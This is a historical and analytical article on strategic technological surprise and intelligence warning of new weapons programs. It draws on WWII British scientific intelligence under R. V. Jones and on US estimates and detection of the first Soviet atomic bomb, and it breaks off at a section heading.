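# Strategic technological surprise and warning of new weapons programs

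## What technological surprise is and what warning has to do

Strategic technological surprise is a development in technology that unexpectedly overturns a state's core planning assumptions and forces a major response. The best-known case is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Governments keep intelligence services partly to avoid such shocks. Since the Second World War, those services have missed some real weapons programs and raised false alarms about others that did not exist or were far smaller than reported. Scholars call both kinds of error intelligence failures, which *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* describes as mismatches between an estimate and what later information reveals.

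Warning is the effort to find a weapons program while there is still time to respond, and to convince someone with the authority to act.

### Kinds of surprise

The definition above shortens one by Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. They sort surprises by when in its life a technology catches leaders unprepared. The first kind is emergence, when the science itself is new. For example, the discovery of prions in 1982 upset the belief that an infectious agent must carry DNA or RNA, and it eventually forced changes in food and blood safety. The second is timing, when something arrives earlier than everyone expected; their example is the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949. The third is unforeseen applications, such as hobby drones that drop grenades, and the fourth is unexpectedly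 fast diffusion, as with the smartphone. The last is the later effects of a technology long in use. Asbestos, for example, had many industrial uses before anyone knew that it caused cancer. They add that several technologies can compound one another, which makes the result even harder to forecast.

They concede that their definition is imprecise. If a surprise is strategic only when it forces a major response, policymakers partly decide which surprises qualify by how they react. Whether an event is a surprise also depends on the observer. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1 shocked Washington in 2025 but surprised few AI researchers.

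The US Defense Intelligence Agency uses an older list of four types of surprise. The National Academies' *Technology Surprise* (2026) adopts the list from a 2009 symposium report. Type 1 is a major breakthrough, such as American stealth aircraft. Type 2 is the revelation of secret progress, as when the world learned in the 1970s that Britain had used a machine, the Bombe, to break the German Enigma cipher. Type 3 is faster progress than expected, as with British radar in 1940. Type 4, also called doctrinal surprise, is a new use of existing means. When Germany invaded France in 1940, it gained its advantage by massing tanks in armored divisions, with infantry and aircraft in support, against weak points in the French line. It did this with the tanks it already had, before its heavy tanks existed.

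Both lists include breakthroughs, timing and application. The agency's older list assumes an adversary, so it also covers deliberate secrecy, while the other list includes diffusion and later effects, which need no hostile intent. The agency's list fits weapons programs better, though its categories overlap. It classes stealth as a breakthrough, but the National Academies note that stealth grew out of the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, so it was also an application of Soviet science, used against Soviet air defenses.

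In *Transformation and Strategic Surprise*, Gray (2005) calls technological surprise improbable and the surprising use of commonly available technology (Type 4) a near certainty. This is a strategist's judgment, not a count of cases, and the historical chapters that follow contain examples of both.

### Capability and intention

An adversary's ability to build a weapon is separate from its intention to build one, and either can exist without the other. When the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, it already knew that the Soviet Union had such missiles. Langan Riekhof and Lin class the episode as a strategic surprise because Moscow had dared to send them within range of the continental United States, an intention Washington had misjudged.

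Capability is usually easier to observe than intention, because factories and test ranges take up space, while an intention may exist only in the minds of a few leaders, who can change it overnight. Intention is even harder to judge when equipment is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. A fermentation plant, for example, can make vaccine or a biological weapon, so possession alone does not reveal intent. When the evidence runs out, analysts rely on assumptions. They often resort to mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary will reason, choose and build as the analysts' own side would.

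### Where the evidence comes from

Analysts look for signatures, the observable traces of a program, such as a building, an emission, a purchase, or a gap in a scientist's publications. An indicator is a signature they have chosen in advance because its appearance should change their assessment. *What is Intelligence?*, a page of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists six sources for such traces, four of which are forms of technical collection, meaning collection by instruments.

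Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and from the emissions of radars and weapons under test. It can reveal a plan if people discuss it on a channel that someone can intercept and read.

Imagery comes from cameras, radar and other sensors. It shows large construction well but reveals little about anything that fits inside an ordinary building. Geospatial intelligence combines imagery with other information about places.

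Measurement and signature intelligence, the least familiar of the six, uses physical measurements of an object or event, such as the seismic record of an underground explosion or the detection of radioactive particles in an air sample.

Human intelligence is information collected from people. Overt collectors such as military attachés do most of this work, according to ODNI, though the public associates it with spies. The most valuable source on a weapons program is a defector or insider, someone with direct access who reveals the program to another state or to the public, because that person may know what the equipment is for. Gray cautions against relying on human sources because agents take years to train and longer to reach a position of trust, their own side may never quite trust them, and having one in the right place at the right time is unlikely.

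Open-source intelligence uses material that anyone can obtain, including commercial satellite images, papers, patents and trade data. Langan Riekhof and Lin think this material gives ample early warning of new technologies and that the hard part is sorting it. This holds only as long as the people developing the technologies publish or trade.

### Failing to detect and failing to listen

A government can be surprised because it had no evidence, or because it had evidence and failed to recognize what it meant. Modern study of the second problem begins with Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). American codebreakers could read top-secret Japanese codes before the attack of December 1941, and Washington could predict most of Japan's diplomatic moves, but the evidence was scattered among agencies. Wohlstetter described the problem as one of separating signals, the few reports that pointed to the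 coming attack, from noise, the much larger mass of reports that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. The signals look obvious afterwards because anyone who knows the outcome can disregard the noise.

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, shifted the blame for intelligence failures from analysts to the leaders they serve. It argues that leaders often dismiss correct estimates, so an intelligence failure is also a policy failure, and reorganizing the agencies will not prevent it. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts applied the argument to Pearl Harbor, Korea and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, and identified political leaders' disbelief as the cause. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, restates the position as a paradox in which failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always in the intelligence system before a major one.

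This may not fully apply to weapons programs, because Betts and Wohlstetter studied attacks. An army about to attack has to move, and movement leaves traces, whereas a program in its research years may be a few dozen people in a laboratory. "Always" is therefore better supported for attacks than for inventions. The evidence is also lopsided, since scholars have mostly studied failures, while successes are less visible and often stay classified.

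In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) proposes grading warnings on a five-step scale instead of sorting them into successes and failures. Each warning gets separate grades for the analysis, its delivery within the government, and its reception by decision-makers.

| Grade | Analysis | Delivery | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Accurate | Clear and effective | Leaders accept the warning and have time to avert, soften or deter the threat |
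| Near success | Minor inaccuracies | Slight delay, still time to act | Some doubt about the right course, but good options remain |
| Moderate success or failure | Gaps or misreadings | Delay or confusion narrows the options | Bias limits the response, yet leaders take some action |
| Significant failure | Incomplete, inaccurate or vague | Too late for the full range of options | Limited action |
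| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | Leaders do not get it in time to act | No understanding, no options or no agreement |

A single warning can receive different grades. Ikani counts the American warning before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as a success, although the invasion went ahead, because the agencies described what was coming in great detail and the Biden administration believed them. The French and German governments heard the same warnings and remained unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians invaded and had to leave overland. Better collection would have done little for either government, because their problem was the one in the last column of the table.

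### The response margin

A warning can be accurate and believed and still come too late. Drawing on Wirtz's earlier work on the 1968 Tet Offensive, Ikani describes a critical point after which a warning loses value because defenders need time to mobilize. The last-minute messages about Japan on the morning of 7 December 1941 may have come after that point.

For a weapons program the same idea fits into a short formula:

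M = (F − D) − (A + C)

The warning time is F − D, where F is the date the adversary fields the weapon and D is the date the defender detects the program. The defender needs time A to assess the evidence and decide, and then time C to field a counter. The response margin is the warning time left after both steps, M = (F − D) − (A + C). When M is negative, the adversary fields the weapon before the defender can field a counter.

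In an invented example, a program takes five years of research and three of production, so F is year 8. The defender detects it at year 2, then needs one year to assess and decide and four more to field a counter. The warning time is six years and the response takes five, so M = 6 − 5 = +1 year.

One year is not much. If the defender notices nothing until production starts at year 5, the warning time shrinks to three years and M falls to −2, so the adversary has the weapon for two years before the counter exists. A year's delay in deciding lowers M as much as a year's delay in detection. If leaders in the base case take three years to become sure instead of one, M is −1. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Thomas Schelling wrote that people hold back until they are certain that the moment for action has come, and that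 by then it is "usually too late". Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024) argues that a military plan that counts on unambiguous warning is a bad plan, because the search for certainty uses up the time to act.

C is the term that a government controls best, since it can begin work on a counter before it has detected anything. The strategist Michael Handel, whom the National Academies quote, drew this lesson from chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar. Germany tested something similar during the Second World War but stopped for fear that the British would learn of it. The British used chaff against German radar anyway. The Germans already understood the weapon, so they could have worked on a defense without first detecting the British program.

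The formula simplifies the problem. Nobody knows F at detection, and D is rarely a single day, because suspicion builds up over months or years. A negative margin also does not necessarily mean defeat. Gray argues that the effects of surprise matter more than the surprise itself and that few states have won decisively by surprise alone, though he makes an exception for large-scale nuclear attack.

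### Why false alarms are common

Reacting to weaker evidence would allow earlier detection and so widen the margin, but it would also cause more false alarms because real secret programs are rare among the places that look suspicious.

Suppose analysts have 100 suspect sites, of which 5 belong to a real program. Their indicator flags 80% of real sites and 10% of innocent ones. On average, it will flag 4 of the 5 real sites and 9.5 of the 95 innocent ones, so only 4 of 13.5 flagged sites, or about 30%, are real. The indicator is a good one, and a flag raises the probability that a site is real from 5% to about 30%, but most flags are still wrong because there are so many innocent sites.

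A second indicator with the same error rates would help if it were independent of the first. About 77% of the sites that both flagged would then be real. If both relied on the same informant, the second would add nothing.

Analysts can also raise or lower the alarm threshold, the amount of evidence they require before they flag a site. The error rates in the rows for a lower and a higher threshold are invented.

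| Threshold | Fires at real / innocent sites | Real sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flags that are real | Real sites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 100% / 40% | 5 | 38 | 12% | 0 |
| Base case | 80% / 10% | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 1 |
| Higher | 60% / 2% | 3 | 1.9 | 61% | 2 |

A higher threshold makes warnings more credible but means more threats are missed. It also delays warning, which the table doesn't show. Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes the analyst's choice as one between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more while the situation changes. In the base case for the response margin, waiting one more year for evidence would use up the entire spare year. At the extreme, an analyst with a high threshold is almost always right but never gives a warning. Betts repeats a story about a man in the research department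 of the British Foreign Office who rejected his worried colleagues' predictions of war every year from 1903 to 1950 and was wrong only twice.

A lower threshold for warning takes more money and attention, and eventually makes people less likely to believe the warnings. The Israeli command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October, when the attack came. Betts, citing Handel, reports that the chief of staff, David Elazar, had lost so much credibility by being wrong in May that he could not persuade his colleagues when he was right. Ikani similarly traces the French and German doubts of 2022 in good part to American claims about Iraq two decades earlier.

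Some apparent false alarms were correct when they were raised. If an attacker calls off an attack because the victim has seen it coming, the prediction turns out false. The same could happen when a government quietly drops a weapons program after others discover it. Any count of past alarms therefore probably makes intelligence services look somewhat worse than they were, though nobody can say by how much.

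A government can use different thresholds for different purposes. In the base case, a flag that is right 30% of the time is enough to justify pointing a satellite at the 13 or 14 flagged sites, but not bombing them, because about seven in ten would be false alarms.

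## Scientific intelligence in the Second World War

In 1939 a British government committee on air defense found that the country's intelligence services could not tell it how Germany was applying science to air warfare. The committee asked for a scientist to join the services, find out why, and recommend a remedy. The job went to R. V. Jones, a 27-year-old Air Ministry physicist, who describes the appointment in his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978). He was due to start on 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland.

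Most of what people know about R. V. Jones's unit comes from Jones himself, and historians dispute his account. Goodchild (2013), in *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence*, compared Jones's postwar writings with wartime documents and concluded that many more people and organizations did the work than readers suppose. Weaver, in *A Most Enigmatic War*, a review of Goodchild's later book, lists the radio interceptors, prisoner interrogators and radar researchers whose work Jones tended to present as his own. Weaver also finds Goodchild's conclusions narrow, because the book covers only episodes in which Jones took part. Jones's account is probably more reliable on how he reasoned than on who deserves credit.

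### The Oslo Report

In November 1939 the British embassy in Oslo received two anonymous letters about German weapons research. They covered radar, rockets, glider bombs, new torpedoes, a fuse that would set off a shell near its target, and a radio method of measuring a bomber's distance from its base. They also mentioned a test site at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. The writer was Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a German physicist at the electrical company Siemens, who was in Norway on business.

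Many officials suspected a German deception because they doubted that one person could know so much and because some details were wrong. Jones took the report more seriously and checked its claims one at a time as other evidence came in. Each claim that held up made the rest more credible. Jones later wrote in *The Scientific Intelligencer* that the unknown author had put Britain permanently in his debt.

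The US official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, states that by November 1939 Britain had "reliable and relatively full information" on German long-range weapons. That seems overstated if it refers to the Oslo Report, which gave rockets only a few lines. If the Oslo Report counts as the first detection, Britain had almost five years of warning before the first V-2 rocket landed, but for most of that time it knew too little to begin work on countermeasures.

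### Knickebein and the crossed beams

The Knickebein system let German bombers find a target at night by radio. A ground transmitter switched rapidly between two aerials that pointed in slightly different directions. One sent dots and the other dashes. Along the line where the two signals were equally strong, the dots exactly filled the gaps between the dashes, so the pilot heard a continuous note. He heard dots if he drifted to one side and dashes if he drifted to the other. A second beam from a different place crossed the first over the target. The crew flew along one beam and dropped their bombs when they heard the other.

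No agent reported the Knickebein transmitters, although their aerials stood a hundred feet high on turntables three hundred feet across, and one was only a few miles from the Dutch border. Jones called this a telling failure in a 1986 lecture published by the Royal Air Force Historical Society (1987). The evidence came piecemeal from other sources. In March 1940 a prisoner mentioned a device called the X-Gerät, which turned out to belong to a related, more precise system. In June codebreakers read a message that referred to Knickebein and to Cleves, a town in western Germany. According to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, the head of the RAF's interception service and his staff did not understand it. He showed it to Jones, who already suspected that the Germans were using intersecting beams. The wording quoted by HistoryNet includes a latitude and longitude. The position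 is in the English Midlands, so the message made sense if a transmitter at Cleves was pointing a beam there.

The last clue came from equipment the British already had, the Lorenz receiver that German bombers carried as a standard aid for landing in poor visibility. Engineers at the Farnborough research establishment noticed that it was much more sensitive than a landing aid needed to be. This convinced Jones that the theory was right, because it meant that the bombers could pick up a distant beam without any unfamiliar equipment for the British to find in a wreck.

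Some experts thought Knickebein was physically impossible because it used short radio waves, which travel in nearly straight lines, while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them. A transmitter and an aircraft are in sight of each other up to a distance of about 3.57 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in meters. For a 30-meter aerial and a bomber at 6,000 meters, that comes to about 300 km. Derby, an industrial city in the Midlands, is more than 500 km from the transmitter at Cleves, so on this reasoning a bomber over Derby would be far below the beam.

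Jones, who was only 28, put his case to Winston Churchill and senior advisers on 21 June 1940. That night an RAF aircraft with a suitable receiver flew north across eastern England to look for the signal. The crew found a beam a few hundred yards wide, with dots on its southern side and dashes on its northern side. They then found a second beam, which crossed the first near Derby, where Rolls-Royce made engines for British fighters. The flight was a good test because Jones had predicted roughly where the beam would be, and finding no beam would have counted heavily against him. The waves bent around the Earth more than the experts had expected, and the sensitive receivers could pick up the weakened signal.

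The CIA's *Scientific Technical Intelligence Analysis* credits the jamming that followed with making German bombers scatter their loads over the countryside for months. But Jones reported in January 1941 that countermeasures against the X-Gerät had so far been almost entirely ineffective, and the staff responsible were so angry that they had the report temporarily withdrawn. When the Germans began using a modified X-beam in 1942, intelligence had given the British enough time to prepare a jammer, but the RAF failed to use it for the first two weeks. Once they did, the share of German bombs on target fell from about 50% to 13%, by Jones's figures.

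### The V-2

Intelligence reports about the V-2, a German ballistic missile, were plentiful but contradicted one another. Agents' reports of German long-range weapons became frequent late in 1942. Agents who later supplied details included Jeannie de Clarens, an interpreter in occupied France whom Woolsey, Larson and Zall honor in *Honoring Two World War II Heroes*. In March 1943 hidden microphones recorded a captured German general telling another about large rockets he had seen on a test range.

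In April the government put Duncan Sandys, a politician and former artillery officer, in charge of an investigation. Hunt's *Lost In Space* describes an intelligence paper from that month that gave the warhead's weight as five or ten tons and the range as 100 or 200 km. One prisoner, whose information on other technology had been good, described a 120-ton rocket with a warhead of 60 to 80 tons.

Photographs of Peenemünde confirmed that the rocket existed. They showed an object that Jones later described as about 45 feet long and nearly 6 feet across, close to the V-2's true size. The British could not determine its weight from the photographs, so they estimated it from the rockets they knew how to build.

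Those rockets burned cordite, a solid propellant, inside a steel case. The whole case had to withstand the pressure of the burning gas, so even the best design available was half cordite and half steel by weight. A cylinder of the size in the photographs has a volume of about 36 cubic meters. Packed with equal weights of cordite and steel, it would weigh about 95 tons. Allowing for a tapered nose and space for the gas reduces that to near the experts' figure of 80 tons. They assumed a warhead of about 10 tons because so heavy a rocket would be pointless with a small one.

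A rough calculation shows why such a weapon also looked impractical. A rocket's gain in speed is v = u × ln(m₀/m₁), where u is its exhaust speed, m₀ its weight at launch and m₁ its weight once the fuel is burned. Suppose u is 2 km per second and the 80 tons consist of a 10-ton warhead, 35 tons of steel and 35 tons of cordite. The rocket then gains 2 × ln(80/45), or about 1.15 km per second. Even with no losses to gravity or air resistance, its range would be about 135 km, less than the distance from Calais to London.

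The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. Pumps forced the two liquids into a small combustion chamber. Only the chamber and its feed system had to withstand high pressure, so the tanks could be thin and light. Propellant made up about 8.7 of the rocket's 12.5 tons. With the same exhaust speed, the formula gives a speed of 2 × ln(12.5/3.8), or about 2.4 km per second, and an ideal range of about 580 km. Losses reduced the actual range to about 320 km, which was still enough to reach London.

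Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser and Jones's former professor, did not believe that a single-stage liquid-fuel rocket could fly 150 to 200 miles. He also doubted that Germany would spend so much on such an inefficient and inaccurate weapon. Germany built the V-2 anyway. Lindemann was wrong about the engineering but had a point about the economics, since the American official history judges the much simpler V-1 flying bomb a more efficient weapon.

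Jones tells this as a story of experts misled by their own experience, but his unit had made much the same mistake. The National Archives' *An extract from Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943) shows that on 26 June 1943 the unit estimated the rocket's weight at 40 to 80 tons. According to Hunt, Jones also thought at first that the warhead might weigh as much as ten tons.

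The error about the rocket's weight led to another about how the Germans would launch it. Sandys (1943) reasoned from the rocket's size and weight, in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, that the launch sites would probably have rail connections and turntables. Lindemann pressed for a search for giant launching tubes. Allied bombers attacked huge concrete structures in northern France, but when investigators inspected seven of them in 1945, they concluded that the Germans had intended only one for assembling and firing V-2s. The rocket needed no more than a small concrete pad, and by August 1944 the Germans could fire it from mobile equipment.

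In August 1943 the British attacked Peenemünde with nearly 600 bombers. Bomber Command believed the raid had delayed the German rocket by four to six months. General Walter Dornberger, who ran the rocket program, put the delay at four to six weeks.

The weight estimate finally fell in the summer of 1944. A test rocket had crashed in Sweden that June, and air intelligence officers who examined the fragments reported that one of its pumps seemed to be lubricated by the fuel passing through it. Jones's unit remembered a similar arrangement from textbook descriptions of machines for liquefying gases, and concluded that the fluid was liquid oxygen. It then searched hundreds of reports from agents and prisoners for mentions of liquid oxygen. The five that mentioned it all described a light rocket with a light warhead. This was a strong test because the unit had selected the reports for their accuracy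 about the fuel, and they also agreed about the weight.

Jones later gave a different version in a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters, published as *Some Lessons in Intelligence*. He credited decrypted messages from the test range in Poland with establishing that the warhead weighed one ton. Hunt adds captured documents, prisoners taken in France, and parts of another rocket that the Polish resistance smuggled to Britain. The accounts are compatible if several sources gave the same answer within a few weeks, but it is hard to tell which source was decisive.

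| Estimate | Total weight (tons) | Warhead (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's account, April 1943 | 120 | 60–80 |
| Jones's unit, June 1943 | 40–80 | – |
| British rocket experts, 1943–44 | about 80 | about 10 |
| Jones's unit, summer 1944 | 12 | 1 |
| Actual V-2 | about 12.5 | 1 |

The high estimates still affected policy that July. Home Secretary Herbert Morrison, whose ministry feared more than 100,000 deaths a month, urged the War Cabinet to begin evacuating a million people from London. V-2s eventually killed about 2,700 people in Britain over seven months.

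Officials then made the opposite mistake. On 7 September Sandys told the public that the Battle of London was over, because Allied troops had overrun the places from which the government thought rockets could reach the city. Five weeks earlier, an intelligence report had warned that about a thousand rockets might exist and that an attack was physically possible. The day after Sandys spoke, a mobile launcher in The Hague fired the first V-2 to hit London.

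### The German bomb and the nerve agents

Jones considered it relatively easy to assess an enemy weapon that one's own side had also developed, and much harder when only one side had it. To show that Germany was not close to an atomic bomb, intelligence had to cover every place where the Germans might conceivably be building one.

The Allies had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, Germany had outstanding physicists such as Werner Heisenberg, and its army had captured uranium in Belgium and a heavy water plant in Norway. This fear was a main reason for the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. But in 1942 the German army gave up direction of its uranium research after concluding that the work would not produce a weapon in time for the war. Britain got some of its evidence about the German research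 from Paul Rosbaud, a scientific adviser to a German publisher who knew many of the physicists. By early 1944 British analysts doubted that any large program existed, but they could not prove that there was none.

Proof of how far the German nuclear program had got came from Alsos, an American mission that followed the advancing armies to find German scientists, papers and equipment. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission's scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read the files of one of Heisenberg's colleagues and concluded that Germany was far from having a bomb. The following April the mission reached Haigerloch, in southern Germany, and found a small experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction. By then the Manhattan Project was a few months from its first test. The Allies had overestimated at least the size of the German program, and their fear of it had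 already changed what they built.

The Allies made the opposite error with nerve agents and missed a real weapon. These chemicals disable an enzyme that the body needs to control its muscles, and they can kill by stopping breathing. A German chemist looking for insecticides discovered the first, tabun, in 1936, and Germany produced roughly 12,000 tons of it during the war. Jones said that failing to discover the nerve agents was probably Britain's greatest failure over a new German weapon.

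The British had received reports of new German chemical agents. In 1943, for example, a captured German chemist described one to British interrogators. But the experts at Porton, the British chemical warfare establishment, were responsible for assessing German chemical weapons, and they dismissed the reports. The British learned that the reports were true when they captured and tested German shells in April 1945. Jones thought Porton had dismissed them probably because the chemicals were new and nobody there knew how they behaved. His explanation is plausible, but it also suits his long-standing argument that outside specialists should not have the last word on intelligence.

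German officials assumed that the Allies had nerve agents too. In May 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist and industrialist, told Hitler that other countries could probably make them, since the underlying chemistry had been published decades earlier. By the usual account, German scientists also noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on related compounds. The Americans had indeed stopped, but to protect research on insecticides. Fear of retaliation in kind was probably one reason Germany never used its nerve agents, though historians disagree about how much it mattered. Each side had assumed that the other's research resembled its own, a form of mirror-imaging.

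### How the unit worked

Jones wanted to use experts, but he described them as spies on the laws of nature, whose reports an intelligence officer should weigh and question like anyone else's. In 1942, photographs of German night-fighter stations showed two large radar dishes at each, only one of which had searchlights around it. Jones's unit correctly concluded that one dish followed the British bomber and the other guided the German fighter. British radar experts thought the second dish was a spare, because that was British practice and because their own sets, unlike the German ones, were not accurate enough to direct an interception that way.

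Jones also wanted to keep the unit small. When new committees on the V-weapons began demanding each piece of information as it arrived, he compared his task to stalking a hare in a field with a committee watching every step, and Churchill gave him permission to skip meetings. Outside scrutiny could still help. In December 1943 the American chiefs of staff suspected that the V-weapons were a German hoax and insisted that someone of their choosing inspect the evidence. Jones resented the demand, but the man they sent, the Princeton mathematician H. P. Robertson, was convinced within an hour and later became his deputy on the V-weapons. In 1993 Jones warned a CIA audience against applying lessons from such a small organization directly to a large one.

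The unit needed access to every kind of source, because each gave only partial information. Codebreakers, photographic interpreters and interrogators worked in separate country houses, and Jones found that each group tended to think its own contribution was the most important. He visited them, explained what the others had found and told them what to look for. This practice also helped him notice gaps in the intelligence. The RAF's interception service missed the signals of Germany's Freya radars from July 1940 until February 1941, when one of Jones's officers took a receiver to the south coast and found them.

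Direct access to decision-makers gets an opinion heard quickly, whether or not it is right. It let Jones take the beam evidence to Churchill within weeks, and Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, also invited him to call if normal channels failed. Lindemann had direct access too. Hunt thinks Churchill's intervention probably helped Lindemann persuade Portal and the other service chiefs to search for launching tubes that did not exist.

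Testing was the best protection against mistakes, including the unit's own. At the V-1 launch sites, Jones and his colleagues found one fuel store with two separate compartments. They inferred that it held two chemicals the Germans already used in rockets, and then found that men trained to handle those chemicals had joined the flying-bomb regiment. The store was also the right size to fuel the twenty bombs usually kept at each site. They concluded that rocket motors drove the V-1, which was the simplest explanation and fitted all the evidence. In fact, the chemicals powered only the launching catapult, and the bombs arrived already filled with ordinary fuel.

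Jones applied the same skepticism to British claims. In 1941 an agent in Czechoslovakia reported that no bombs had fallen within miles of a factory the RAF thought it had hit. Jones told Lindemann, who pushed through an investigation in which bombers photographed the ground as they attacked. Some crews resented it as a slur on their courage. The photographs showed that, on average, only one-fifth of the bombs had fallen within five miles of their targets.

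## Detecting the first Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–1949

Allied troops were occupying Germany, so the Alsos mission could determine how far the country had got with an atomic bomb, but no such mission could enter the Soviet Union. American analysts had to estimate from outside when Soviet scientists would finish a bomb. In 1947 the US armed forces began work on a separate system to detect the first test. The most probable date in the analysts' estimates was almost four years too late, but the detection system picked up the test of 29 August 1949 within five days.

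### The estimates

In October 1946, analysts in the office that became part of the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would be able to produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. They described their paper as "educated guesswork". Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that the analysts' later estimates became more precise but less accurate because they put increasing weight on 1953.

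The best-known estimate is the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum to President Truman dated 6 July 1948. The CIA judged mid-1950 to be the earliest date by which it was "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would have completed a bomb, and mid-1953 the most probable date. It admitted that it could not determine the exact state of the project and had extrapolated from its information using American, British and Canadian experience.

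| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | None given; range of 1950–53 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given; doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors | Mid-1953 |

The test came about ten months before the earliest date in the 1948 memorandum and nearly four years before the most probable one, mid-1953. Nearly four years is the fairer measure of the error, since the CIA had called the early date only remotely possible. Later accounts often mention a single figure. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the memorandum as evidence that the test came at least five years early, which matches neither date. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, understated the error. At a closed congressional hearing in October 1949, he spoke of a few months until the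 chairman read out the mid-1953 date. Burr (2009), in a collection of declassified documents, reports that CIA analysts repeated that date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion.

### Why the estimates were late

The analysts thought a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet Union back. The United States and Britain controlled most of the known rich ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. Prewar geological surveys suggested that even this low-grade ore was scarce.

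Good evidence of a large Soviet bomb program came from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant there had begun making very pure calcium, a metal that can separate uranium metal from its ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. No other industry needed so much calcium of that purity. Analysts calculated that this much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and in June 1947 they noted that this pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel an atomic bomb. But they reasoned that Soviet uranium reserves could not support such a project, and concluded that the Soviets had enough metal for only a very small experimental reactor. They could equally have concluded that their estimate of the reserves was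 too low. In July 1948 the CIA raised that estimate, and with it the number of bombs it expected by 1955, but it still thought 1953 the most likely date for the first one.

The analysts also misjudged the type of reactor. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, and the practical choices were heavy water and very pure graphite. By July 1949 American intelligence had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water program but had not heard even a rumor of suitable graphite. In comments on that month's estimate, the State Department wrote that a graphite reactor "cannot however be dismissed". It also reported signs that the Soviets had finished a plutonium extraction plant, but suggested that they might have built it before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. The Soviets had started up a graphite reactor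 near Chelyabinsk in June 1948, a few weeks before the CIA sent Truman its memorandum. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the head of the Soviet program told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

Access to the Soviet program was poor throughout because the secret police ran the nuclear sites, which lay deep inside the country. By March 1948, CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out. The CIA also gave the Soviet bomb little attention. Steury counts about 80 estimates by its analytical office between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to it.

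Espionage helped the Soviets, but nobody in Washington had measured how much. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first American bombs. He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb used against Nagasaki, and the Soviets copied the design for their first test. AFSA (1950), the American codebreaking agency of the time, recorded that Fuchs appeared under a cover name in Soviet messages from 1944, and that the FBI and British intelligence identified him in August 1949, the month of the test. The CIA's estimators could hardly have allowed for Fuchs himself, but they also assumed that espionage had not helped the Soviets at all. According to Steury, they still held this view in July 1950, months after Fuchs had confessed.

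Burr thinks spying saved the Soviets a year or two. The actual test came almost four years before the estimated date of mid-1953, so espionage probably accounts for no more than about half of the error. The Soviets also benefited from knowing that a bomb would work and from the US government's published account of how it built its own.

Historians disagree about how much the organization of intelligence was to blame. Vince Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies* argues for centralized control of atomic intelligence. In the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, Rovner replies that the main obstacle was that scientists outside government found it increasingly hard to take part. Neither explanation fits the Bitterfeld case well, because the CIA's analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project, and already had the evidence.

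### Building a detection system

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a former banker who had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether anyone was watching for a Soviet test. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, three Navy scientists who worked on the problem, write in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that he was surprised to learn nobody was watching. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, gave the job to the air force.

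An atomic explosion in the open air throws up radioactive debris, which the wind can carry for thousands of miles. During American tests in the Pacific in spring 1948, the air force found that aircraft could collect this debris on filter paper. Weather studies showed that air from the Soviet Union would cross the Pacific, where American planes could sample it. By spring 1949, WB-29 weather aircraft were flying regular patrols from Alaska. The crews changed the filter papers every three hours but did not know what the papers were for.

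Northrup and Rock, in an insiders' account of the program, describe a long fight over money. The program's managers asked for $30 million for their first full year and received $6 million. A committee chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led Los Alamos, was willing to pay for research on debris sampling and on telling explosions from earthquakes, but thought listening for distant sound waves had little promise. The intelligence estimates likely weakened the case for funding, since they implied there would be nothing to detect for at least a year, and probably four.

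### The 112th alert

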